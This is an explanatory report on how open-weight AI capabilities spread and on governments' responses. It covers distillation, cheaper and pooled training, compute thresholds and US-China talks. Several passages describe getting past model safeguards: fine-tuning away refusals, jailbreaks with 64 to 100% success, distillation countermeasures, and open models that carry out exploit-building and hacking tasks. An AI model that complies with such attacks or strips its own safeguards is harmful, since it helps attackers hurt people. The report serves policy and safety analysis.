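The best open-weight model keeps coming from a different company, which also matters for an agreement. In the spring, CAISI rated DeepSeek V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested. In June it rated GLM-5.2 as probably the best open-weight model, and in July it rated Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at hacking. GLM-5.3 then took the lead in hacking. If one of these companies had stopped publishing weights, the lag would have grown by a few months at most.

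### Cheaper training and shared methods

Capabilities spread partly because training gets cheaper. Suppose that a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing power each year, and that better methods mean a given result needs only a third as much of it. These rates are in line with past estimates. Together they cut the cost by a factor of 1.37 × 3 = 4.11 a year, so a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost

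$1 billion ÷ 4.11² ≈ $59 million

two years later. It would cost about $243 million after one year and $14 million after three. Many companies and governments that could never spend $1 billion on a model could find $59 million.

The idea comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023). *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* calls this widening of the field the access effect. It also describes an opposing performance effect, in which the leaders benefit from the same improvements. In the example, a company that still spends $1 billion after two years gets the equivalent of a $17 billion run at the original prices. If it has doubled its budget each year, it gets the equivalent of a $68 billion run. Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to keep discovering new abilities first, which would give governments some warning of what will later be widely available.

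The performance effect is reassuring if safety depends on who is ahead, but less so if a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability. A model that could help design a pandemic virus would be just as useful to a terrorist after leading developers had built something better. Their lead would help only if they used it to develop defences.

Falling costs alone don't explain why the lag testers find is so short. At the same rates, a $1 billion run would still cost about $620 million after four months and $440 million after seven. Epoch's data suggest that followers spend far less. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, and their scores on Epoch's index differ by less than the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as much. Methods that improve threefold a year would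 account for a factor of only 1.7 over that period. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and the benchmarks may overstate Kimi's abilities, but followers probably have advantages besides falling costs.

Later developers can read about methods that someone else paid to develop. OpenAI introduced the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, and published a paper describing its method, so others did not have to repeat its failed experiments. Even without a paper, it helps to know that something is possible. Once one developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to train it, so whether any organisation publishes its weights matters more than how many can afford to spend $59 million on training.

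### Distillation

Followers can also learn directly from the leaders' models, without needing the original weights. To distil a closed model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning are particularly valuable, because the new model can learn the steps as well as the result.

Much of the evidence that Chinese companies do this on a large scale comes from American companies and officials. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder argues that K3's test results fit the accusation. K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at building exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain few examples of exploit building.

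That is weak evidence, because a company that had put less effort into its model's hacking ability would show the same pattern. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips despite American export controls, which could explain part of K3's general ability without any distillation. Within about two months of the K3 test, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits. Whether or not Zhipu achieved this through its own training, blocking the skill in closed models had not kept it out of open ones for long.

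Anthropic introduced new defences in October 2026. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes how they work:

- Users can no longer edit the history of a conversation, which had been a way to extract the model's reasoning, and older models can't see the reasoning of newer ones.
- A two-stage system looks for patterns of requests that suggest someone is copying a model's abilities in bulk. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, meaning that the system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use.
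- Anthropic lowers the usage limits of suspected accounts, then bans them, and it charges for some malicious requests even if they return nothing useful.

According to Anthropic, these measures cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%, and the company banned tens of thousands of accounts. The measures also reduced its revenue, took engineering time, and may disrupt legitimate customers.

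Even so, a 90% cut may leave enough examples, because distillation can work with very few, though copying a frontier model's full range of skills takes far more. A developer can also switch to another company's model, which is why Anthropic has asked its competitors and the cloud platforms to adopt similar defences. This is another weakest-link problem, because a developer needs only one poorly protected service of similar quality. The defences also don't prevent distillation from open-weight models, which people can run without an account that a company could ban.

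### Which safeguards survive publication?

UK AISI points out that monitoring, filters and bans depend on controlling access, so nobody can apply them to every copy of a published model. That leaves the safeguards the developer has built into the weights, usually trained refusals.

People who have a model's weights can often remove its refusals. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel found thousands of versions of advanced models on Hugging Face with their safeguards deliberately removed. They included hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

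OpenAI had expected this. Before releasing gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks, tested the result, and decided that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. A testing rule could sensibly require the same approach, since it makes the developer test the most dangerous version it can produce. Özcan and colleagues object to the comparison with available models, because each new release raises that baseline and makes the next one easier to justify.

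Many users don't need to modify the model to get help with hacking or sensitive biology. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building an exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. It refused none of the non-profit SaferAI's offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their normal protections.

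Closed models have weaknesses too. Researchers at the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested, but it also found that one model took experts 40 times as much effort to break as another released six months earlier. Developers of closed models can make such improvements to a model already in use, while publishers of open-weight models have to wait for their next release.

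A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They filtered the data by searching for terms related to biological threats and using a second model to classify the flagged documents, which took less than 1% of the total training compute. The models trained on filtered data scored far lower on tests of knowledge about biological threats than a model trained on unfiltered data, and about as well on unrelated tests.

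O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 training steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, had failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. This makes sense, because those defences train a model not to output facts it still contains, while a filtered model has to learn the facts from scratch.

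Filtering has limits, though. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could still use it. The attack used about 0.05% as much text as the original training, and a government or large company could use much more. The models were also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and larger ones may be better at filling gaps from related knowledge. Filtering suits biology, where some of the dangerous knowledge is in specialised papers. It would be much harder to use against hacking, because writing an exploit draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

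Because no filter catches all the dangerous material in training data, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) proposes a method that directs dangerous knowledge into a particular set of weights during training, then deletes those weights. In a test that removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a common method of making a finished model forget. This is a useful improvement but not a permanent barrier, and the test involved general biology, not weapons.

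Earlier work gives reason for caution about all such results. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2024) re-examined two defences that their inventors had described as resistant to tampering, and found that small changes to the attack defeated them. A finding that a safeguard survived 10,000 steps therefore shows only that it resisted the attacks that were tried. Caution is also warranted about Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot weakened the model's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights, but this protection lasts only as long as nobody trains the skill back in.

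### A release is permanent, but the danger can change

When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the weights once they were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A published model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. Much of what a model achieves depends on the software around it, which lets it use tools or divide a job into smaller parts. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best software of this kind raised success on a set of programming problems by almost 40% compared with a basic setup. People will keep improving such software for years after a model is released. The developer of a closed model can test it again and withdraw it, but a published model can't be recalled, so a safety test before publication needs a margin for future improvements.

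Defences also improve, so an old model may become less dangerous over time. The lag is useful mainly because it gives defenders time to make these improvements. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They had about five months before Fasano and colleagues reported that an open-weight model had similar abilities. But after a flaw is found, someone has to write the fix and users have to install it, and the Firefox experiment showed that a model like GLM-5.3 can be used to attack between those two steps.

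## Can large models be trained without large data centres?

Companies with large data centres trained most of the capable open-weight models and then chose to publish them. An agreement that persuaded those companies to stop publishing would slow the spread of new capabilities, unless people without a large data centre could train comparable models themselves. They can already train a respectable model by pooling chips over the internet. The largest well-documented example, Covenant-72B, is about as good as a leading open-weight model from 2023. Training it took less than 1% of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5.

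### Why training normally needs chips close together

In a large training run, many copies of the model train at once, each on its own group of chips. At every step, each copy processes different examples and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. The copies then average their gradients and all make the same change, so they stay identical. The gradient has one number for each weight, so at every step the copies exchange a set of numbers as large as the model.

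For a model with 72 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per number, that is 144 gigabytes, or 1,152,000 megabits. Sending it once over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes

1,152,000 ÷ 100 = 11,520 seconds ≈ 3.2 hours.

A training step in a data centre can take less than a second. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts the links between machines in a data centre at tens of gigabytes per second, more than a thousand times faster than a connection of 100 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a larger case, in which a model of 671 billion parameters is trained over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Each step would take about 8 days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

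Every chip also has to wait for the slowest one, and a single failure can stop them all. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A data centre has spare machines and can restart from a saved copy of the model. Volunteers' computers may drop out every few minutes, and Avraham and colleagues point out that ordinary training software would make little progress between restarts.

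### Training separately, then combining the changes

The solution is to let the copies drift apart for a while. In local SGD (short for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights), each copy trains alone for many steps before the copies average their weights. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, or Distributed Low-Communication training, developed this idea for language models. One round works as follows:

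1. Every participant starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Participant m trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting anyone, and ends with weights θₘ.
3. Each participant calculates its overall change, θₘ − θ, and shares it.
4. The participants average these changes and use the average to update the shared weights, from which the next round starts.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and three participants finish with 0.53, 0.56 and 0.59. The average change is +0.06, so local SGD would set the shared weight to 0.56. DiLoCo also uses the changes from earlier rounds, so a weight that keeps moving in the same direction can move further.

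*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested the method with eight participants and 500 steps per round, which cut communication by a factor of 500. The resulting model predicted text slightly better than one trained in the ordinary way with the same amount of data and computation, with a perplexity of 15.02 compared with 15.30 (lower is better). But the largest model in the paper had only 400 million parameters.

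Adding participants makes each unit of computation less useful. Epoch AI takes its estimate of this loss from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Going from one copy of the model to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result (1.5^(log₈ 10,000)). Nobody has tested the method with close to that many copies.

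Later methods also make each exchange smaller. Covenant-72B used one called SparseLoCo (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). It divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Participants keep a record of what they left out and add most of it to the next round's changes. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 73 times fewer than the 65,536 bits needed at 2 bytes per number. (Lidin and colleagues report a reduction of more than 146 times because they compare with 4-byte numbers.) The 144 gigabytes shrink to about 2, and the 3.2 hours to about 160 seconds.

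These savings multiply. Training Covenant-72B took very roughly 150,000 steps, judging by its batch size and number of participants. With a 3.2-hour upload at every step, communication alone would have taken about 55 years. Exchanging changes only once every 30 steps, as its participants did, would cut that to less than two years, and compression would cut it further, to about nine days.

In practice, each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and an average of 70 seconds of communication. Sending 2 gigabytes at 110 megabits per second, the upload limit Lidin and colleagues give, would take longer than that, so either the connections were faster or the limit applied separately to each of a participant's eight chips. INTELLECT-1, an earlier and much smaller model, needed 8.3 minutes of communication for every 38 minutes of training.

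Other improvements deal with delays and failures. Streaming DiLoCo exchanges different parts of the model at different times, while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, also has a central program combine whatever updates have arrived without waiting for the rest. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight independent groups of chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training. Model quality was about the same in tests of models with up to 9 billion parameters. *SPICE* (November 2026) has participants exchange small selections of weights directly, and reports less loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

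All these methods require every participant to hold a complete copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. Another approach gives each participant only some of the model's layers. Participants then have to pass intermediate results to each other constantly, which is normally even harder over the internet, but Avraham and colleagues compressed those results by a factor of about 100. They used this approach to train Pluralis-8B, mostly on consumer graphics chips.

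### What people have trained this way

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × parameters × tokens. For Covenant-72B that gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The table compares pooled runs with two conventional models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. The scores are from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all the models in the same way.

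| Model | Hardware | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | Pooled | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Not tested |
| INTELLECT-1 | Pooled | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B | Pooled | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Pooled | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
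| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is the first of these pooled models to match conventional ones of similar size, though it did slightly worse than Llama 2 on some tests, including HellaSwag, which tests predictions of how everyday situations continue (80.6% against 84.3%). The comparison is imperfect because the models were trained on different data, and Covenant-72B had the advantage of a web-text collection that researchers prepared after Llama 2 came out. *ImportAI 449* (2026) notes that Llama 2 dates from 2023. Among recent models, Kimi K2.5 took about 12 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and GPT-5 about 140 times as much, according to the estimates given earlier.

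Covenant-72B was open to anyone with the right equipment, and participants earned rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. A program called a validator tested whether each contribution improved the model and chose up to 20 for each round. At least 70 participants contributed at some point. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips, which cost about $50 an hour, according to Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*. A network with these requirements is more like a group of small firms renting servers than volunteers lending their laptops. Macrocosmos runs a competing project, but its conclusion that almost no one can join on these terms seems fair.

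Pluralis-8B is closer to the volunteer ideal. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times, and the network was 63% as efficient as a data centre. This openness limited the run's scale, and it used only about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's compute.

Macrocosmos's Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, and TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralised run ever announced. But a model's capability also depends on how much computation goes into training it. Orion ran on 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres, and even at their full rated speed, those chips would need about a year to match the computation used for Covenant-72B. The announcement shows that a model of this size can be trained at about 65% of data-centre speed over ordinary internet connections, but it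 doesn't show that anyone has trained a capable one.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes a more radical design, in which each part of a model has its own training target, so a worker can improve one part without waiting for signals from the others. On a small text-prediction task, the assembled model performed almost as well as one trained normally. The design is a company's proof of concept, and nobody knows whether it would work for a large model.

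Pooling also works for the later stages of training. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by using more than 800 machines to further train an existing open-weight model of 32 billion parameters through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which scattered machines can do with little communication. However, Kryś and colleagues cite benchmark results in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional data centre.

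Projects outside the big companies can get much more computing power from one large donor than from many small contributors. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run with openly published code and data that uses computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. The run will take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

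### How far could pooled training grow?

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest pooled runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years. Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, or around mid-2031.

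Epoch AI doubts that the growth will last that long. It expects engineers to overcome bandwidth limits by combining existing methods, although each slightly reduces quality and nobody has tried them all together at scale. The harder problem is persuading enough people to contribute hardware. The world had computing power equivalent to about 15.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest single site had less than 2% of it, but a pooled project could attract only a fraction of the rest.

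Two precedents give an idea of how large that fraction might be. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. Running at that rate for 100 days would provide

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is about 40 times Covenant-72B and similar to GPT-4. This is probably generous, because Kryś and colleagues warn that AI training is a very different kind of work from protein simulation. The other precedent is Bitcoin, whose participants own roughly $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a frontier run in 2025. Bitcoin's participants invested because they expected to make money, so a training network would probably have to pay its contributors well to reach that size.

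Epoch AI concludes from these cases that pooled networks could grow between 30 and 3,000 times larger, but won't catch up with the frontier this decade. The evidence from 2026 supports its caution. If the largest pooled run had kept growing 20-fold a year after Covenant-72B's publication in March, it would have reached about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December. Neither Pluralis-8B nor Orion-100B comes close to that. Nine months is a short period, though, and one large project could restore the trend.

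Frontier companies are still building large data centres. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) attribute Meta's Muse models to a cluster that draws power on the scale of a gigawatt in *Inside Prometheus*. Covenant-72B, by contrast, never combined contributions from more than 20 participants at a time.

### One company with many sites

Large companies use low-communication training too, but they do so because it is easier to find enough electricity in several places than in one. The biggest runs already need more than 100 megawatts, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini 1.5.

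Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional methods over the same distance. In a simulation with eight data centres, the paper's method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for conventional training.

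These links are still 20 to 50 times faster than the 100-megabit connection in the earlier example, and the company owns everything at both ends. It has reliable chips and staff at every site, and it doesn't need to check whether participants are cheating. A frontier company can copy any improvement that volunteers make, and these advantages mean it will usually get more out of the improvement than they do. A government also has only one company to deal with, however many sites the company uses.

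### Does this defeat rules based on computing power?

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on compute thresholds, which apply a rule only to models that took more than a certain amount of computation to train. This approach depends on such training runs being few and easy to find. Kryś and colleagues describe several ways low-communication training could undermine it. In what they call compute structuring, a developer might divide a run among several cloud providers so that each part falls below the reporting limit. Capable models could also come from a wider range of groups. Authorities may find scattered hardware harder to detect than a single huge site, and if nobody is in charge of a run, there is no one they can order to stop it.

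The last of these problems is still mostly hypothetical. Covenant-72B depended on its validator and on storage from Cloudflare. For Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research ran the program that admitted new machines. A government with authority over those companies could have interfered with either run. Kryś and colleagues expect that to change, since some developers openly aim to remove every central point of control.

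Splitting a model among participants has mixed effects on safety. Avraham and colleagues stress that no participant in their system ever holds the full weights, so none of them could leak or misuse the model alone. But Pluralis hosted the service that saved copies during the run, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model. A future network without such a service would make the model impossible to steal, but also impossible to give to a safety tester.

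Soon after OpenAI released o1 in 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that compute thresholds were unlikely to last. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies, but a higher one would miss small models that better methods have made capable. He added that anyone who wants to avoid a published threshold can use it to work out how small each part of a run has to be. Ball wasn't worried about the leading companies, and he considered training on millions of personal devices unlikely. He said nobody knew whether a run could span data centres with different owners or mix different kinds of chip. Both now look possible at moderate scale, because Covenant-72B combined hardware from independent owners and Google has mixed two generations of its own chips.

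In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing power, call fears about decentralised training overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites, so a government knows whom to watch. Cloud companies know who rents large amounts of computing power and could share that information to catch a customer who splits up a training run. Anyone building data centres secretly would still need large sites and a lot of new fibre-optic cable between them. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training on ordinary computers.

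Part of this disagreement comes from using "decentralised" in two senses. Heim and Pilz have the stronger case on frontier models, which need so many chips that the chips' owners are easy to notice even if they spread them across many buildings. Low-communication training doesn't reduce the computation a model needs, and may increase it, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful. The fibre-optic argument has weakened, since Google's experiment used links that data centres can often get from existing networks. Rahman's 2026 paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that distributed training leaves a gap in rules written for large, easily detected clusters, and that regulators should write rules that close it.

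Ball's case is stronger for models behind the frontier. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 times the compute of Covenant-72B, and even a network the size of Folding@home would fall well short of it. But if training methods keep getting three times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take a 27th as much in three years. That is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only eight times the compute of Covenant-72B. Pooled training could therefore produce a model as dangerous as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today without catching up with the leaders, and a threshold that stayed at 10²⁶ would not cover such a model.

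For now, downloading a strong model without restrictions is easier than making one through pooled training. Kryś and colleagues suggest that pooled training would matter most if the companies that now publish weights stopped doing so. Even then, a network could improve the last good models they had published instead of starting from scratch. Transformer points out that reinforcement learning needs less communication between chips than pre-training, so it may be the first kind of advanced training that governments find hard to monitor.

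## What have governments agreed so far?

Governments have signed many statements on AI since 2023, but none requires a country to stop developers from publishing model weights. Nearly all of these documents are voluntary. The main treaty deals with human rights and has no separate rule for open-weight models. In 2026 the United States and China started talks about AI incidents. Those talks may matter more than the statements, though the two governments have published few details.

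### Summits and a treaty, 2023 to early 2026

| Instrument | Who joined | Binding? | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | No | No specific provision |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu | No | A promise to protect unreleased weights |
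| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, September 2024 | Signatories include the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom | Yes, for those that ratify it | No specific provision |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom | No | General support for "open" AI |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No | A favourable mention of open-source applications |

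At Bletchley Park in England, governments agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and said they were particularly worried about hacking and biotechnology. Later summits attracted more countries but focused less on danger, with the Paris and New Delhi meetings giving more attention to investment and access. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement but signed the one in New Delhi.

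The Seoul commitments contain the strongest promise about releases. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below limits it would set itself. Zhipu signed, and two years later it published GLM-5.3. The release didn't necessarily break the promise, since Zhipu chose its own limits and no outside body had the authority to check them. Moonshot and DeepSeek were not among the original signatories.

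The Council of Europe convention requires its parties to make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party chooses how to deal with private companies. The convention doesn't cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use, so it has little effect on training. A state that has ratified it may have to respond when someone uses a published model to violate people's rights, but it doesn't have to restrict the publication of models.

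### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel writes a yearly summary of the evidence on non-military AI and may not recommend particular policies. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state. The General Assembly scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and its listed topics include open AI models. Countries that attend don't have to change anything, so the dialogue's value depends on what they go on to negotiate.

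The panel could help by supplying facts that rival governments both accept. For example, DeepSeek and the American government's testers disagreed by six months about how far behind V4-Pro was. Negotiators who rely on such different figures will disagree about how much time a rule on releases would gain, and neither government has much reason to trust the other's estimate.

### The Chengdu Statement and China's new organisation

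The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has 21 member economies, including the United States and China. Its digital ministers met in Chengdu, China, on 23 July 2026. In the Chengdu Statement, APEC (2026) encouraged members to support open-source AI that has "strong security assurance" during both development and use, and to respect security, data protection and intellectual property. The Chinese minister who chaired the meeting called it the first APEC statement to secure ministers' cooperation on open-source AI, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). A day later, officials repeated the sentence about security assurance in APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026).

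This is the closest the United States and China have come to a shared position on open-weight models, but it commits them to very little. The ministers only "encourage" support. They didn't define strong security assurance or choose anyone to assess it. That same month, Moonshot was preparing to publish Kimi K3, which attempted every cyberattack that British and American testers asked it to carry out. An American official could therefore argue that K3 lacked strong security assurance, and a Chinese official could disagree, without either contradicting the statement.

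The vague wording probably made agreement possible. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, told The News International that it offers a way forward for governments hesitant about open models but wanting to test and use them. It could become more useful if large buyers, such as government departments, turned "assurance" into specific tests that a model must pass before they use it. This would give developers a commercial reason to improve their safeguards, but people who download a model to commit crimes would ignore the tests.

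In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that China pitched it to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating. The organisation has no known power over what companies in member countries publish. Its members joined to get access to AI, so they are unlikely to use it to restrict open weights. It might help them learn to test the models they download.

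### The Security Council session

On 23 September 2026, the heads of two leading American developers told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments for shared rules. The Council can impose duties on every UN member, as it did in 2004 when it ordered all states to pass laws against private groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Either the United States or China could veto a similar resolution on AI.

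Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be fairly easy to agree on, because the Biological Weapons Convention has banned such weapons since 1975, whatever tools people use to make them. Verifying compliance is much harder, because the convention has no inspection system, and negotiations to add one collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Open weights make verification harder still, because people can run the models on their own computers, where nobody keeps records of what they ask about pathogens. A ban on use would therefore also need a rule about which models developers may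 publish, and countries disagree much more about that.

Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg points out that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it is in a race it can't escape. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chaired the UN panel, wanted AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". The word "demonstrably" makes this a demanding standard, because developers would have to show that a system is controllable before others rely on it.

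Pakistan is a founding member of China's new organisation. The country's foreign minister agreed that people must keep control of AI, but warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American export controls on chips, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI. He cited his company's use of a Chinese open-weight model to investigate that summer's attack as evidence. Amodei's company sells closed models and Delangue's depends on open ones, so each recommended an outcome that would benefit his own business, but that doesn't make either of them wrong. Rich companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification. Delangue's example shows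 that open models help defenders, but not that they help defenders more than attackers.

### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, an assessment by specialists, says it is uncertain how much the summit's new communication channels will achieve.

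The talks began in September, when the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. The meeting was part of wider trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue held within them, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement gives AI safety the attention of senior officials, but the same officials are bargaining over tariffs, so a trade dispute could interrupt the safety talks.

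Xi then visited Washington. On 24 September Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (Department of Justice). Within two days both governments had announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News judged in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

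*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to "AI". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration now uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government's text did not use it. Negotiators will need to watch this difference if they write more detailed rules, because other people use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, and a channel limited to those would exclude the models that people can download today.

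Both governments expected another exchange in November. On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

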